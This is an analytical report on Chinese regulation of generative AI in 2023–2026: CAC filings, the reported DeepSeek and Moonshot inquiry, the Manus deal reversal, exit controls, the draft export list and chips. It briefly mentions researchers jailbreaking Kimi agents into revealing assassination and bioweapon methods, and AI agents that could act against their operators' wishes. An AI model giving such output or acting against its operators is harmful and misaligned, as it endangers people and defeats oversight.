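| Register apps that run on a cleared model | Local CAC offices | After it |
| Inspect AI providers and suspend services | CAC and other departments, each in its own field | After it, partly under the older Cybersecurity Law |

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published its draft of the generative AI measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Industry figures and legal experts made many of their objections in public, according to Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, put the draft into English. The final text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. The main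 differences are these:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Banned output | Providers retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
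| Users | Must give their real identity | Must sign a service agreement if they register |
| Who must file | Every service for the public | Services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| New fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public gets no service |

The first two changes probably mattered most. A language model writes by predicting likely words, so its developer can't guarantee that every answer is true but can show that it tried to improve. The draft's fines mattered little, because Alibaba's competition fine was about 182,000 times their maximum and companies still faced much larger penalties under the data laws.

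The draft applied "core socialist values" to what a model generates, and the final text kept that requirement. The New York Times report overstates the retreat, because it says the draft required all training data to reflect those values and follow China's information controls.

The exemption for research may also be a smaller concession than it looks. In the English translation, the draft covers research and development as well as public services, but the Chinese sentence can mean that the draft covers only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. On that reading, the final text only spelled out a limit the draft already contained.

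Companies did have some influence on the text. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. Baidu reportedly lobbied for milder rules, and it had an interest in them because it had released a chatbot to invited users a month before the draft appeared.

But companies also had allies inside the government. The NDRC, the state planner, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final measures, after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the order of signatures as a sign of influence. At the time, the NDRC was pressing for officials to check new rules for their economic effects. The title of an analysis by the scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", reflected the mood. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what companies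 could win if the agencies were united against them.

The CAC still supervised the companies. They had to file their services and were legally responsible for what their models produced. The final text even added a duty to report banned output to the authorities.

### Registering a chatbot

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Article 17 of the measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A popular chatbot would almost certainly qualify, since people can ask it about the news. The company then goes through these steps:

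1. It assesses the chatbot's security and prepares its algorithm filing, which includes the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.
2. It applies through the local CAC office, in this case Shanghai's.
3. Officials check the chatbot. Specialist CAC teams have concentrated on how often models give acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment.
4. The national CAC completes the filing and publishes it.
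5. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

If another company builds a travel app on the same model, it only has to register the app with its local CAC office.

Developers do much of the compliance work before they apply for approval. TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, wrote detailed security requirements that made it clearer to developers how to comply, though the Carnegie Endowment still considered them highly burdensome. In practice, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's output, according to Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. This gives the CAC something close to operating control, but only over a narrow range of subjects. Developers still decide how large the model is, what it is good at and when it is ready.

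The 2022 algorithm provisions give regulators 30 working days to register an algorithm once the papers are complete. The 2023 measures set no time limit for the security assessment and provide no appeal. The CAC's notices on completed filings do not include waiting times or refusals. A company that fails the assessment can presumably fix the chatbot and try again. If it launches anyway, regulators can warn it, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Zhipu warned investors before its Hong Kong listing that regulators might not always find it compliant.

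For a large public chatbot, this procedure probably works as a permit, although it is officially a filing. The draft required the security assessment before launch, and the final Article 17 no longer contains the word "before". But the Carnegie Endowment describes the CAC as "approving applications".

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has become much faster at completing filings for generative AI services. It completed 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, plus 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It completed 133 filings in September and October, or just over two a day, which suggests that local offices do much of the checking or that most checks are fairly routine.

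The apps are growing faster. Local offices registered 68 in May and June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 224 in September and October.

These totals count services rather than models, and a company's customer service bot counts as much as DeepSeek's chatbot. Recent filings include AI assistants that run on Honor and Xiaomi phones, and one human-like service. Very few of the 1,245 can involve frontier AI.

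The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the CAC is relatively relaxed about chatbots partly because they answer one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen does less damage to the Party than a post that millions of people share.

### What a developer may do without asking

Under Article 2, the measures do not cover generative AI that companies, universities and other bodies develop and use but do not offer to the mainland public. If Alibaba trained a model far better than any on the market and used it only to write its own software, the measures would not require it to file the model, test it or tell anyone that it existed. They also do not cover services that only people abroad can use.

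The exemption ends when the company launches a public service. Article 7 then applies to the data used to train the model, and under Article 19 inspectors can ask where that data came from and how the algorithm works. A developer that hopes to launch therefore has a reason to choose its training data carefully from the start. The rules have less influence over a company that never plans to launch.

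The exemption makes sense if the main danger is that forbidden text will reach millions of people, because a model used inside a company can't spread it that widely. It makes less sense for other dangers, because an AI agent could break into computer systems or act against its operators' wishes before any public launch.

In January 2026 Xi told senior officials that AI must not "spiral out of control". Mint reported that government guidelines on AI agents that year made "safety and controllability" a basic principle, but guidelines normally have less legal force than the 2023 measures. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths, while Chinese rules concentrate on information and data.

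Even public models may be tested little for such dangers. According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. If the researchers used a version that the CAC had cleared, the CAC either missed this problem or did not test for it.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. It also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude, so that some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting answers from an American one. Moonshot had said in July that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its design, not from distillation.

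On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Officials had interviewed executives and staff at the companies' offices, according to a summary in The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States.

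The public evidence for the inquiry is essentially one article in The Information, which cited unnamed people. Other outlets relied on that article. Stan (2026) wrote in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that her publication had not verified the story and that neither company had commented publicly. The story is still plausible, because the allegations concern the kind of data that the CAC has protected since the Didi case.

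The CAC reportedly summoned all seven companies before concentrating on two. The number of exchanges attributed to each company does not explain why the CAC chose those two. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek.

The content of the requests is a better explanation. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes two of Anthropic's examples. DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau, including data for comparing a person's movements with police records. Moonshot allegedly relayed requests involving footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military facilities. A company can distil Claude with questions it makes up, but these requests would have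 sent Chinese police and security data abroad.

The CAC could act under the Data Security Law or under Article 11 of the generative AI measures, which forbids providers from illegally passing users' inputs to others.

The affair also casts doubt on how much the CAC learns from registration. Apps must display the name of the model they use, yet if Anthropic is right, two of China's best-known developers were using a foreign model to answer some customers. The CAC seems to have acted only after an American company published the evidence. It may have known earlier, but it is hard to see why it would have waited.

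The CAC had not decided on any penalty when the story appeared. In 2021, by contrast, it froze Didi's sign-ups on the day it began its review. State investors joined DeepSeek's second funding round in the autumn of 2026, so they presumably did not expect the CAC to cripple the company.

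## Who controls the people, money, chips and model weights?

China's rules on generative AI cover services for the mainland public, so they give the CAC little power over a company that sells its technology abroad or moves there. Other parts of the government claimed that power in 2026. The state planner (NDRC) undid the sale of an AI company that had already left China, unnamed agencies began deciding whether leading AI engineers could travel, and the commerce ministry drafted a list of AI technologies that companies would need permission to take out of the country. Most of these powers are for stopping something from leaving, and they don't let officials decide what the engineers build. The United States also has a lot of influence over which chips Chinese developers can use.

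### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out complex tasks with little human help. The agent runs on large Western models, and the company does not train its own. Xiao Hong and others founded the company in Beijing in 2022 and developed the agent there and in Wuhan. In early 2025 state media hailed Manus as the next DeepSeek.

That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Lv in *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*. In June Manus announced that it would move its headquarters to Singapore. In July it moved about 40 of its 120 key technical staff there and laid off the others. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked access to its website in China.

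People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus had not asked Chinese regulators for approval. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, which carries the Reuters report, says that as a Singapore business, Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, could avoid both American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on how such firms send technology and capital abroad.

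Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Days later, in January, the commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment. In March the NDRC summoned Xiao, the chief executive, and his co-founder Ji Yichao, both based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

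On 27 April the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw the deal. Its notice did not name Meta, which replied that the purchase had fully complied with the law. The two sides had apparently discussed concessions before the order, including a possible departure by the founders, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Beijing then gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, and threatened penalties if they did not.

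Chinese lawyers disagreed about what Manus had done wrong. Liu Anbang of DeHeng Law Offices told Lv that the central question was whether the company's core technology was on China's list of controlled exports. If it was, moving engineers and code to Singapore could have been an illegal export. Xia Bikang of Yenlex Partners thought Manus might have exported illegally when it moved, before Meta was involved. But the NDRC acted under the rules on foreign investment and published no reasoning. To use those rules, it had to treat a Singapore company as a Chinese business.

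Carl Li, a lawyer at Zhong Lun, concluded that regulators now look beyond where a company is registered and may consider where it did its research and where its founders come from. Founders had often used Singapore to get foreign funding, but this broader scrutiny made moving there a less reliable way to avoid Chinese control.

Beijing had no obvious way to enforce such an order abroad. Meta had already built the technology into its own systems, Benchmark and other investors had received their returns, and Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. The exit bans were probably Beijing's best leverage, because Meta could not make full use of Manus while its two leaders could not leave China. Some former investors, including Tencent, also planned to cooperate.

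The companies complied, but slowly. Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. If that were the whole price, Meta would lose about half of what it had paid. Later that summer, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would delete some customer data (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*).

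The NDRC took Manus away from its owner, but none of these reports describes officials choosing a new owner or telling the company what to build.

### Engineers who must ask before they travel

Xiao and Ji were under investigation when they were banned from leaving the country. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader restriction on people who were not suspected of anything. Government agencies had told some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before going abroad. The restriction covered founders, researchers and executives, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Bloomberg story as carried by The Straits Times. Officials chose people they considered important to the country, regardless of seniority.

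State companies already restrict their executives' travel. Before the new restrictions, some private AI engineers had to report foreign trips, though not always to get permission. In 2025 officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. So the change was small for some engineers and large for others. Bloomberg's sources did not name the agencies or say how many people were affected. They said the restrictions were not necessarily connected to Manus.

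*China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek had asked some staff to hand in their passports. If the report is accurate, this is a stronger control than an approval procedure, because an engineer without a passport can't leave the country while her application is pending.

The evidence that the controls extend to engineers' families is much weaker. In September a manager at a Shanghai immigration agency said the firm was especially cautious about helping technical staff at leading technology companies, and their families, move abroad. The manager's account, reported by the Financial Times and repeated in the Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks*, does not show that the government had issued any order about relatives.

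The government did publish a new rule on leaving the country. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reported on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed it as a State Council decree. The decree, Order No. 841, has 19 articles and took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives Xinhua's official Chinese text with an English translation. The regulation's first article says it aims to keep administration orderly and to protect travellers' lawful rights and national sovereignty, security and development.

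Article 4 of China's new exit and entry rules matters most to AI companies. 聯合新聞網's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* quotes the Chinese text, which lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving the country who have broken rules on export control or technology trade and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The department must tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons and how to challenge the decision. But it may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a technology case could easily be treated as a matter of national security.

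The technology clause sets no time limit. By contrast, citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can be kept in China for six months to three years after they return, according to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*. The lawyer Dai Menghao told the Financial Times that the phrase "may endanger" gives officials considerable discretion.

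CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on trade controls, thought the regulation gave a clear legal basis for exit bans like those on the Manus founders. It read Article 4 as covering threats to national security even where nobody had broken an export rule. The quoted sentence seems narrower because it requires both a breach of some rule and a danger, though a lawyer could argue about which rules count.

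The regulation does not explain the approvals that Bloomberg reported. 宋 and 管 (2026) pointed out in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the order creates no general requirement for permission to leave. An Alibaba engineer who has broken no rule should therefore be free to travel under Order 841. If she still has to ask permission, her employer or some agency is applying a different instruction, which may not be public.

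Officials said the order responded to people who left China to gamble, commit fraud or transfer technology illegally. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Prior, thought Beijing was worried about a weak economy and money and talent leaving the country. Both explanations can be true. The technology clause fits the official account better because it was written for people with controlled knowledge, but Gao's view better explains the pressure on people who move money abroad.

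Travel controls make it harder for an engineer to accept a job in California, which gives her Chinese employer and the government more leverage over her. They don't give the state a say over her daily work. The controls could also lead some engineers to leave China before they are important enough to be put on a list. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expected restrictions on movement to do more damage than tighter control of capital.

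### Money going out and money coming in

Li Qiang signed a second decree, on outbound investment. The State Council published it on 1 June, and it took effect a month later. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) described its aims as further opening the economy and protecting investors and national security. Earlier rules on outbound investment came mostly from single ministries, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, noted that this was the first systematic set with the rank of a State Council regulation.

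Han Kun also analysed the regulation's main clauses and identified three changes that matter to founders. The regulation covers investments by individuals as well as companies, controls what investors move abroad along with their money, and creates a security review for overseas investment. The old NDRC measures dealt with investment by enterprises. A founder who uses her own savings to set up a company in Singapore may therefore now need to satisfy regulators about both the investment and any technology she takes with her.

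The State Council's executive meeting approved these rules on 17 April, ten days before the NDRC's order against Meta, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The order therefore did not cause the rules, but officials had been investigating the sale of Manus since January, so the case may have shaped the draft.

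At meetings that summer, officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups, and Bloomberg reported that Beijing had moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. The United States restricts such investment too. Start-ups therefore have more reason to take money from Chinese companies and state funds, as DeepSeek did in its two funding rounds, or to list in China. This gives the state some influence over them, although DeepSeek's founder kept voting control.

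### The draft export list

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counted six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

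Over roughly the month before 8 July, the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. NDRC officials also attended. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The participants discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also talked about treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law.

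Two of the sources said officials were very worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. In June the American government had ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models, though it later partly lifted the order. Chinese officials therefore had a recent example of a government treating AI models as controlled exports.

At a May roundtable summarised in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court, some legal experts proposed a strict system. Companies would file basic open-source tools, put more advanced ones through a security review, and keep the most sensitive frontier models in China or unpublished. The October draft was milder.

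#### Which models the draft covers

The most important entry covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy), its source code and its design. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, meaning that many weights.
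- The model ranks in the global top ten on a recognised measure at the time of export.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had passed the calculation test, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models passed the size test, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The results differ because many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their weights for any one task, and such models can be very large without needing much computing power to train.

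A company could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, but the top-ten test is harder to avoid. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people use a model, safety and training efficiency, but it doesn't say who would do the ranking. Rankings often differ, as ChinaTalk pointed out, and a model could qualify by doing well on one measure. Officials would have a lot of room to decide that a popular model counts.

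A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a loosely defined category in the Data Security Law. The draft exempts a model if no more than 0.1% of its training data is important data and the developer meets other conditions, such as ensuring the model does not reproduce the important data. A developer that trained on 10 trillion words could include up to 10 billion words of important data. The draft would ban outright the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

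The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, treated the data test and the size test as one condition. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal listed them separately. A huge model trained on ordinary web pages would be covered by the list only under the lawyers' reading.

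#### What counts as an export

The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it reaches a foreign customer. The main cases, based on the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, are these:

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, website or paid online connection | Not an export |
| Runs a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not an export |
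| Has already published the weights | Not controlled |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Export with an automatic licence |
| Installs it on its own servers abroad | Export, may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on servers abroad that someone else owns | Export, normally needs an ordinary licence |

If the next version of Kimi had 3 trillion parameters, Moonshot could sell online access to customers in Germany without a licence. To publish the weights, it would have to apply, and it would expect quick approval. To install a private copy on a German bank's servers, it would probably need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. The state would gain most in this last case. Private copies are a common way to serve companies that don't want their data to leave their premises.

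Automatic licences still require an application, so officials would know about a new open model before the public did, and the government could change how it handles them. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was not stopping the flow of open models but was making clear that it could. That is a fair description of the period before a release, but afterwards anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, and no Chinese agency can take them back. ChinaTalk pointed out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the list takes effect.

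The companies had some chance to influence the draft. The ministry said it had heard the views of major companies, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the consultation had begun in the first half of the year. The July talks had covered limits on open models, and the October text treated those models more leniently than any other controlled export. Developers may have persuaded the ministry, or the government may never have intended to stop its most successful developers from publishing their models, since it had already endorsed open-source AI that March.

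The ministry called the revision of the list routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors thought it was more than routine because the additions concern industries where China has a growing lead. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the analyst Lian Jye Su interpreted it as a response to Western restrictions. China had used the list this way in 2020, when it added algorithms after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business.

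#### Registration began at once

Most of the announcement was a proposal, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the deal is already under way. This applies when a company sells the technology abroad or licenses it to a foreign user, or when the technology's Chinese owner comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk thought the last condition turned the Manus case into a general rule. It had found no earlier revision of the list that introduced a registration requirement alongside a draft.

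On 22 October the account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and licensing them overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) described this as approval. That word may be too strong for the registration itself, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguished registration from a licence and said its purpose was to learn about exports and guard against risks. The post was also obviously meant to reassure companies that they could go on selling abroad.

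DeepSeek had released no model above 2 trillion parameters. It may have registered because some of its models rank in a top ten, or to be safe, since a company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

The comment period ended on 15 November, and Akin's summary of 20 November still described the list as a proposal. The thresholds and exemptions may change until the ministries publish a final version, but the duty to register remains in force.

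### Chips: two governments, one squeeze

The most capable models need thousands of advanced chips, and the best chips have come from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Many Chinese developers then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. In November 2026, after a scandal around Nvidia drew attention to this practice, the United States said that data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients computing power above a certain level. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, found that Chinese developers had largely lost access to newer and more powerful chips.

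It was too early to measure the effect. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, described the industry's mood as worried but not yet depressed, and his essay on it circulated widely before someone took it down. Zhang Yi, who runs a research firm, expected acute short-term pressure on training and new data centres. Companies that build apps on other firms' models will probably be affected much less, because few of them train their own.

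Beijing had also been discouraging Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. That September the Financial Times reported that the agency had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The CAC announced the summons, but the instruction to the companies became known only through unnamed sources.

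Local governments also offered money. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, after technology companies complained that these chips consumed more power. The companies apparently could not reverse the policy, but they got compensation for it. The discount is an example of steering, because a developer may refuse it but will then pay more for power than competitors that accept it.

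The American limits may push Chinese AI developers to switch to domestic chips, which Beijing's pressure had not fully done. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese developers would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If these efforts succeed, Washington will lose much of its leverage and Beijing will gain some, because Beijing can influence Chinese chipmakers more easily than American ones.

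The October draft would also require licences to export designs for advanced AI chips, some memory chips, and systems that connect more than 10,000 AI chips. Chinese companies that send a design abroad for manufacture could get an automatic licence. Without that exception, the rule would make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories.

### Faster, slower, more open?

The table sets out who acted in 2026 and how openly:

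| Action | Issued or signed by | Companies consulted? | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit bans on Manus's founders, March | Unclear; the NDRC had just questioned them | No, but officials questioned the founders | Nothing; the press reported it |
| Order to undo the Manus deal, 27 April | NDRC's foreign investment review office | Talks about concessions | A one-line notice |
| Travel approvals for AI staff, May | Agencies not named | Not reported | Nothing |
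| Rules on outbound investment, 1 June | State Council, signed by Li Qiang | Not reported | Full text |
| Exit and entry rules, 31 July | State Council, signed by Li Qiang | Not reported | Full text |
| Draft export list, 16 October | Commerce and science ministries | Yes | Draft, with a month for comments |

None of the reports on these actions describes Xi Jinping taking part in the decision. Li Qiang's signature doesn't show who decided either, since the premier signs every State Council decree. Announcement No. 48 says the ministries published the draft "with approval" but doesn't name who approved it. ChinaTalk linked the export list to Xi through a 2020 speech in which he connected protecting intellectual property with national security. The speech shows that the policy fits his views but doesn't show that he ordered it.

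The Manus order is the most likely to have reached Xi. The NDRC issued it about two weeks before his planned summit with President Trump, and officials would have taken a risk by blocking a large American purchase then without asking the leadership. As with Ant, though, this is an inference from how Chinese politics usually works.

The government moved more slowly in the AI cases than it had against Ant or Didi. In 2020 it stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech, and in 2021 the CAC opened its review of Didi two days after the listing. The NDRC took about four months to order Meta to give up Manus, and the commerce ministry spent at least four months talking to AI companies about the export list before it published a draft. Part of the reason is that stopping Ant's sale after its scheduled date would have cost the public money, whereas Meta had already completed its purchase.

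The government handled the draft export list more openly than most of the crackdown. AI companies knew for months that export limits were coming and could argue about them, whereas financial regulators published their draft lending rules one day before Ant's listing collapsed. Manus's experience was more like Didi's during the crackdown. Both companies made a move that no regulator had clearly forbidden, and the government afterwards wrote a rule that would apply to the next company to try it.

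Officials explained less in the Manus case than SAMR had in its long decision on Alibaba. Other founders could not tell from the NDRC's notice whether Manus's offence was the sale, the move to Singapore or taking engineers along. The travel approvals are even less clear, since an engineer told to ask for permission may not know which agency decides or what would get her off the list.

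## Do lessons from shopping and ride-hailing apps carry over to frontier AI?

The crackdown is a fairly good guide to who could stop a Chinese AI developer, but not to who would run its technology. The agencies that punished Ant, Alibaba and Didi still have their powers and have gained new ones, and AI founders know what happened to Jack Ma. But the power to cancel a share sale doesn't give officials the ability to train a model. Beijing also wants frontier AI much more than it wanted online consumer loans, so it would lose more by halting a developer.

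### What Xi has said about AI

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. The Politburo holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, with a lecture by an outside expert followed by a speech from Xi. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, and wanted companies to lead the innovation system. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for technology monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Four days later he visited a Shanghai incubator for companies building large models, 聯合新聞網 reported.

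On 20 January 2026, Xi told ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. He also told provincial governments not to spend recklessly on it. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* explained that earlier enthusiasm had left data centres with unused computing power. Xi's warning that new technology must not "spiral out of control" seems to come from the same speech.

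On 30 January Xi chaired a Politburo study session on "future industries". The official summary, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, does not mention AI by name. Xi again wanted companies to lead and asked regulators to combine flexibility with "effective oversight".

Xi Jinping made his fullest public statement on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had given the keynote a year earlier (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). In his speech, Xi encouraged open source, said AI must stay "always under human control", and asked for constant improvements in measures "to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

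Specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS called it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, because she read the January warning as covering new technologies in general. She doubted that he meant a system pursuing its own goals, the danger that worries AI safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas leaders used to mention it last or in passing. She left open whether the change was sincere or meant to make China look like a responsible leader abroad.

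### What the speeches can't show

These remarks are good evidence that Xi cares about AI and has set a general direction. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions were about technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

Study sessions are much weaker evidence that Xi decides what happens to particular companies. ChinaTalk reports that officials can spend three months preparing a session and hold as many as three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually broadcast views the leader already holds and seldom introduce new policy. One exception was a July 2023 session on military governance, which came before a purge in which nine generals lost their posts. The public sees only summaries, or texts that appear late. The Party journal Qiushi, for example, published Xi's 20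 January speech a hundred days after he gave it.

Xi's speech encouraging open source shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell who decided a policy. He gave it only weeks after officials had discussed restricting open models, and the October draft of the export list treated those models leniently. Xi may have settled the argument, but ministries usually help prepare such speeches, so he may have been announcing what they had already agreed. He was also speaking to foreign governments, many of which use Chinese open models and would have been alarmed by talk of restrictions.

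Two central commissions could be the link between Xi's general remarks and particular decisions. Xi chairs the internet commission, which is the body closest to AI regulation and has the CAC as its office. The Central Science and Technology Commission, the body closest to AI research, was created by the Party in 2023 to coordinate research policy, and the science ministry does its office work. Press reports name Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Party's top committee, as its head, so Xi probably does not chair it. Neither commission publishes enough about its meetings for outsiders to tell which AI decisions, if any, it has taken.

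Ding is nonetheless the senior official who appears most often with Xi and Li on AI. He took part in a State Council study session on AI that Li led in February 2026 (ECNS, *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application*, 2026). He was with Xi in Shanghai in July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). In October he discussed AI governance with foreign executives, including Apple's Tim Cook (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026). Attendance lists are weak evidence of influence, but they suggest that Xi delegates much of the work.

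### Why the old lesson might hold

The legal case for carrying the lesson over is that officials have at least as much veto power over AI developers as they had over platform companies. Alibaba and Tencent are subject to the same competition law as in 2021, and any developer with Chinese users is subject to the data laws that the CAC cited against Didi. The CAC's reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot concerns data leaving the country, which was also the original worry about Didi. A developer now also needs the CAC's clearance before it offers a popular chatbot to the public.

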